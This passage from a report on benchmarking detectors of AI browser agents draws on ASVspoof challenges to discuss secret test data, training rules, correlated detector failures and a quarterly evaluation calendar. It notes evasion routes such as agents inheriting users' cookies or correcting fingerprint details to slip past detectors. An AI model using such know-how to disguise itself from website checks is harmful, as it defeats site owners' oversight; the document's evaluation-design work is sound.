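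A combined policy changes which visits the detector has to judge, so the test has to change too. The earlier site had 990,000 human visits and 10,000 agent visits a month. If 80% of the human visits come with tokens, 2,000 agents sign their requests and 1,000 agents use their owners' tokens, the detector has to judge only 198,000 human visits and 7,000 agent visits. With 3% error rates, it wrongly flags 5,940 human visits instead of 29,700. It makes 6,150 errors in total, slightly fewer than the 7,000 that would occur on these visits without a detector. When it judged all the traffic, it made three times as many errors as having no detector.

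The calculation assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same on the remaining visitors, but they probably would not. People without tokens are more likely to have old devices or privacy browsers, which resemble automation, and agents that neither sign nor borrow a token are more likely to be hiding. The tester should measure both error rates again on that traffic before setting the threshold.

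## Running the test: secret data, training rules and repeat editions

If developers tune their detector on the test data, no error measure can correct for it. Organisers therefore have to decide which data to keep secret and what developers may train on. They also need a plan for replacing the test, because both fakes and detectors change.

### The four sets of data in 2021

For ASVspoof 2021, participants had labelled recordings from 2019 and a large package of new recordings without labels. The package combined three sets.

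| Set | What participants received | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Recordings with labels | Tuning the detector |
| Progress | Recordings without labels, and up to three scored submissions a day for six weeks | Checking whether changes helped |
| Evaluation | Recordings without labels, and one submission within four days | Ranking the teams |
| Hidden | Recordings that participants did not know were different | Finding out what the detectors relied on |

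A team could check its detector on the progress set up to 126 times. Yamagishi and colleagues report the best results at each stage.

| Task | Start of progress phase | End of progress phase | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone (minimum t-DCF) | 0.315 | 0.182 | 0.218 |
| Replay (minimum t-DCF) | about 1.0 | about 0.7 | 0.682 |
| Deepfake (EER) | 11.6% | 0.10% | 15.64% |

The t-DCF weights differed slightly between the two phases, so the small changes in the first two rows mean little. The drop in deepfake performance was larger. Liu and colleagues report that 23 of the 33 deepfake entries had an EER below 10% on the progress set, but that none got below 15% in the evaluation.

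The main cause of the gap was real speech from collections that the progress set lacked, so adding more recordings like those already in the set would not have helped. Luck cannot explain a gap this large. The progress set for that task had 5,768 real recordings and 53,557 fakes, so if a team tried 126 equally good detectors with a 10% error rate, the luckiest would look only about one percentage point better than it was. In the telephone task, the progress set covered four of the seven line conditions, and most teams' results held up fairly well.

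An agent test would face both problems, because its progress set would be small. Suppose the set has 100 agent visits, and a team submits 126 independent versions of a detector that each miss 10% of agents on average. There is a 63% chance that at least one version misses three or fewer of the 100 visits. Limiting each team to one scored submission a week would reduce this effect. The progress set should also contain some agents and groups of people that are missing from the development data, and the evaluation set should add others.

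ASVspoof 5 also had a progress set, and participants did not know how many attacks it contained. *Learn from Real* (2024) also reports tests of its detector on the 2019 data and In-the-Wild. Testing on other datasets like this is sensible for any developer with a good progress score.

### Keeping the data secret

ASVspoof participants run their detectors on their own computers, so they have the test recordings and could label them by ear. In the evaluation plan for ASVspoof 2021, Delgado, Evans and colleagues (2021) required teams to score each recording independently and forbade them to adapt a detector to the evaluation data. Teams also had to describe their systems, but only 34 of the 54 that submitted scores did so. The organisers did not name the others in the results.

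Collecting the detectors is safer than handing out the data. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which took entries from September to November 2026, asked teams to predict whether an AI system had answered a test question correctly. Teams submitted code, and the platform ran it on records the organisers had never released. After the deadline, the organisers freeze the ranking and review the top entries by hand. The ten best teams must publish their code.

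This would work for open-source agent detectors, but not for most commercial ones. For example, Resemble AI does all the scoring for its agent detector on its own servers (Rijo, 2026, *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*). Such a company sees every test visit and could treat those visits differently if it recognised the test site. The organiser should therefore buy the service through an ordinary customer account and use a new web address in each round.

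The test can also leak to the agents. AI companies' crawlers copy web pages for training, so a later model may have been trained on the test site or a paper that describes it. Fayolle and colleagues put their sites on a randomised domain and published their code and prompts. This lets others repeat the study, but the next test needs a new site and new prompts.

The rule that each item must be scored independently does not suit websites, because live detectors legitimately use earlier visits. DataDome's filter, for example, began flagging Brave users after about ten requests. An organiser could let detectors use earlier visits but not later ones. The share of agents must then be realistic, because a detector that compares visits could gain much more information from a test where half the visitors are agents than from a site where 1% are.

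### Closed and open training conditions

The 2021 rules also banned all outside speech, including models trained on it. This made the comparison between teams fair but excluded the technique that later worked best. After the challenge, researchers used a model pre-trained on outside speech to reach an EER of 2.85% on the deepfake data, compared with the winner's 15.64%. Some of that gain may come from working on a test whose results were already public. Liu and colleagues suggested two training policies for future editions, one strict and one relaxed.

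ASVspoof 5 adopted this idea, with its closed condition as the strict policy and its open condition as the relaxed one. The open condition allowed outside data and pre-trained models only if they had no speakers or recordings in common with the evaluation set or the material used to make it.

This restriction is hard to enforce because developers of pre-trained models and test organisers use the same public recordings. Some of the ASVspoof 5 audiobook readers also appear in Libri-Light, a very large collection often used for pre-training. A model trained on Libri-Light might recognise these readers' real speech better than other people's, and the test would then overstate how well it recognises real speech in general.

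Wang and colleagues therefore barred models pre-trained on Libri-Light. They allowed models pre-trained on LibriSpeech, a smaller audiobook collection, and removed its speakers from the evaluation set.

The open entries used very different training data. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) describes models pre-trained on LibriSpeech and about 500 hours of fake speech that the team generated. The winning team, T45, added the 2021 data and what *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) calls its own business data. Outsiders cannot easily check business data for overlap, or tell how much of the win came from the data rather than the design.

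For agent detectors, a closed condition would show which method learns most from the same labelled visits, while an open condition would show which product a website should buy, because its results would also reflect what each seller has learnt from its customers' traffic.

Overlap would take a different form on the web. A volunteer's browser may have years of cookies that a detector such as reCAPTCHA can use. This is a fair cue, but Fayolle and colleagues note that an agent, Claude for Chrome, can inherit the user's cookies. The test should therefore include agents in browsers with a real history and people in fresh browsers. Each round needs new people, machines and network addresses, and sellers should declare any earlier contact with the agents' makers.

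### When the leading detectors are nearly the same

In the open condition of the ASVspoof 5 countermeasure track, all five leading entries used wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, two pre-trained speech models. In the closed condition, leading entries often fed a mel spectrogram, a map of the sound's frequencies over time, into a ResNet, a type of neural network first developed for images. Wang and colleagues worry that detector design has reached a bottleneck and that progress now depends mostly on better data and combining systems.

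Similar designs are a risk for buyers as well as researchers. Suppose a site installs three agent detectors, each of which misses 10% of agents. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of agents get past all three. But if they all rely on the same trace and so miss the same agents, 10% get through. The site would also wrongly reject more people with three detectors than with one, unless all three wrongly rejected the same people.

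Agent research already shows some of this sameness. The FP-Agent study used FingerprintJS, a script that reads details of the browser, and Fayolle and colleagues based their own script partly on FingerprintJS. An agent developer who corrected those details could weaken detectors trained on either dataset. Organisers should publish the share of agent visits that both detectors in each pair miss, because a fifth-ranked detector that catches what the others miss may be more useful than the runner-up.

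### A slow series and fast-changing agents

ASVspoof editions have usually been two or three years apart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis and conversion methods in the 2021 edition dated from before 2020. Researchers also keep using each test long after the challenge. For example, *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) presents a new detector developed under the closed rules of the 2024 challenge.

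Agents change much faster. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, Fayolle and colleagues recorded three versions of the agent Browser Use and ten versions of the browsers it ran in. They could not find a version number for ChatGPT Agent, so they reported the dates of its visits. They also could not find version numbers for reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile or Cloudflare's bot-blocking tools. If an agent passes one of these defences in January and fails in March, a tester cannot tell whether the agent or the defence changed.

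It would help if the organiser kept one scripted bot and one agent with a downloadable model as references, both with fixed software, and ran them against every commercial detector each month. If their pass rates change, the cause is either the detector or the reputation of the organiser's network. Running them from two networks would help to tell which.

The organisers also criticise their choice of speech, which has been in English in every edition and mostly read aloud, largely from one source per edition. Wang and colleagues say that even the speech in ASVspoof 5, with its varied microphones and rooms, may be far from how people talk elsewhere. Testing agent detectors on a single website would have the same weakness, so each round should use several unrelated sites, such as a survey, a shop and a sign-up form, in more than one language.

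Old bots should stay in the test as well, because a detector tuned only to the newest agents could miss them. MaryTTS, an old synthesiser, was the hardest attack in the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, and the simple download programs cURL and wget got past Cloudflare's free blocking tools in 2026.

### Shared tests announced by December 2026

No organisation appears to have announced an evaluation that tests outside entrants' agent detectors on the same secret data under fixed rules. The datasets by Choudhary and colleagues and by Xu and Li are those research groups' own tests.

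The closest thing to a common test set is MIMICTRACE, which *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* introduced in November 2026. It records behaviour and browser details, and its server checks that the visitor entered the right values, so an agent cannot pass by loading a page and doing nothing. The paper tests existing detectors with their original models and decision rules, and runs separate experiments on unseen devices and families of agents. Because the benchmark is open, future developers can train on it, so a ranking of detectors would need other data.

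Companies also publish their own comparisons. On 29 October 2026, Resemble AI said its detector had caught at least 98.8% of disguised agents, while six widely used tools had caught between 3.1% and 14.8%. Rijo points out that the company named the tools but did not publish the number of visits, the list of agents or how often its detector flags people as agents. The last figure matters because a detector that flagged every visitor would score 100% on this test.

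Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11–13 December, is the closest thing to a shared event. Participants will collect real agent activity, simulate agents or build tools to tell whether a person is steering an agent, which is a different question from whether a visitor is an agent. Judges will assess the projects, and there are $8,000 in cash prizes, but the announcement does not describe a common test set. The simulated agents could still be useful in a later evaluation because their type is known by design.

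### A calendar for a standing evaluation

ASVspoof 2021 took about five months from the first evaluation plan to the workshop. An agent evaluation could run a shorter round every quarter.

| Week | Organiser's work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Publish the rules and costs, and release the last round's visits with labels as development data |
| 2–7 | Run the progress set, with one scored submission a week |
| 8 | Collect and freeze the submitted detectors, buy the commercial services, and open new test sites |
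| 9–10 | Record people, agents and old bots on the same days, with the frozen reference at the start and end |
| 11 | Score every detector once, analyse the hidden subsets and review the leading entries |
| 12 | Publish the results |

Recruiting people, especially those who use only a keyboard or a screen reader, would probably be the largest cost. An organiser with less money could reuse recorded human visits in alternate rounds, but only to test detectors submitted as code, because a commercial service has to monitor live visits.

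The organiser should check the following in every round:

1. **Independence.** Companies may help to supply agents, but the people who set the rules and see the secret data should not work for a company with an entry. Google, for instance, makes both reCAPTCHA and web agents.
2. **Agent records.** Each visit needs a date, the exact prompt, and the versions of the agent, model, browser and automation tool. If a version is unavailable, the record should say so.
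3. **Detector records.** These should include the version or date, the settings, the threshold and the raw verdict for every visit. If a commercial detector changes during the two recording weeks, the organiser should report the periods before and after separately.
4. **Training declarations.** Every team states what data and pre-trained models it used, and whether it had seen any of the test agents before. Entries without a declaration do not appear in the ranking.
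5. **Hidden subsets.** One could contain people using a browser that Playwright has opened, to show whether a detector is reacting to the browser or to the visitor.
6. **Retirement.** A set of visits counts towards one ranking only. The organiser then releases most of it with labels and keeps a tenth secret, to check later whether new detectors do better on the released visits than on the others. A test site closes after two rounds, or sooner if its address becomes public. Old bots stay in the test, but they make fresh visits to the new sites.
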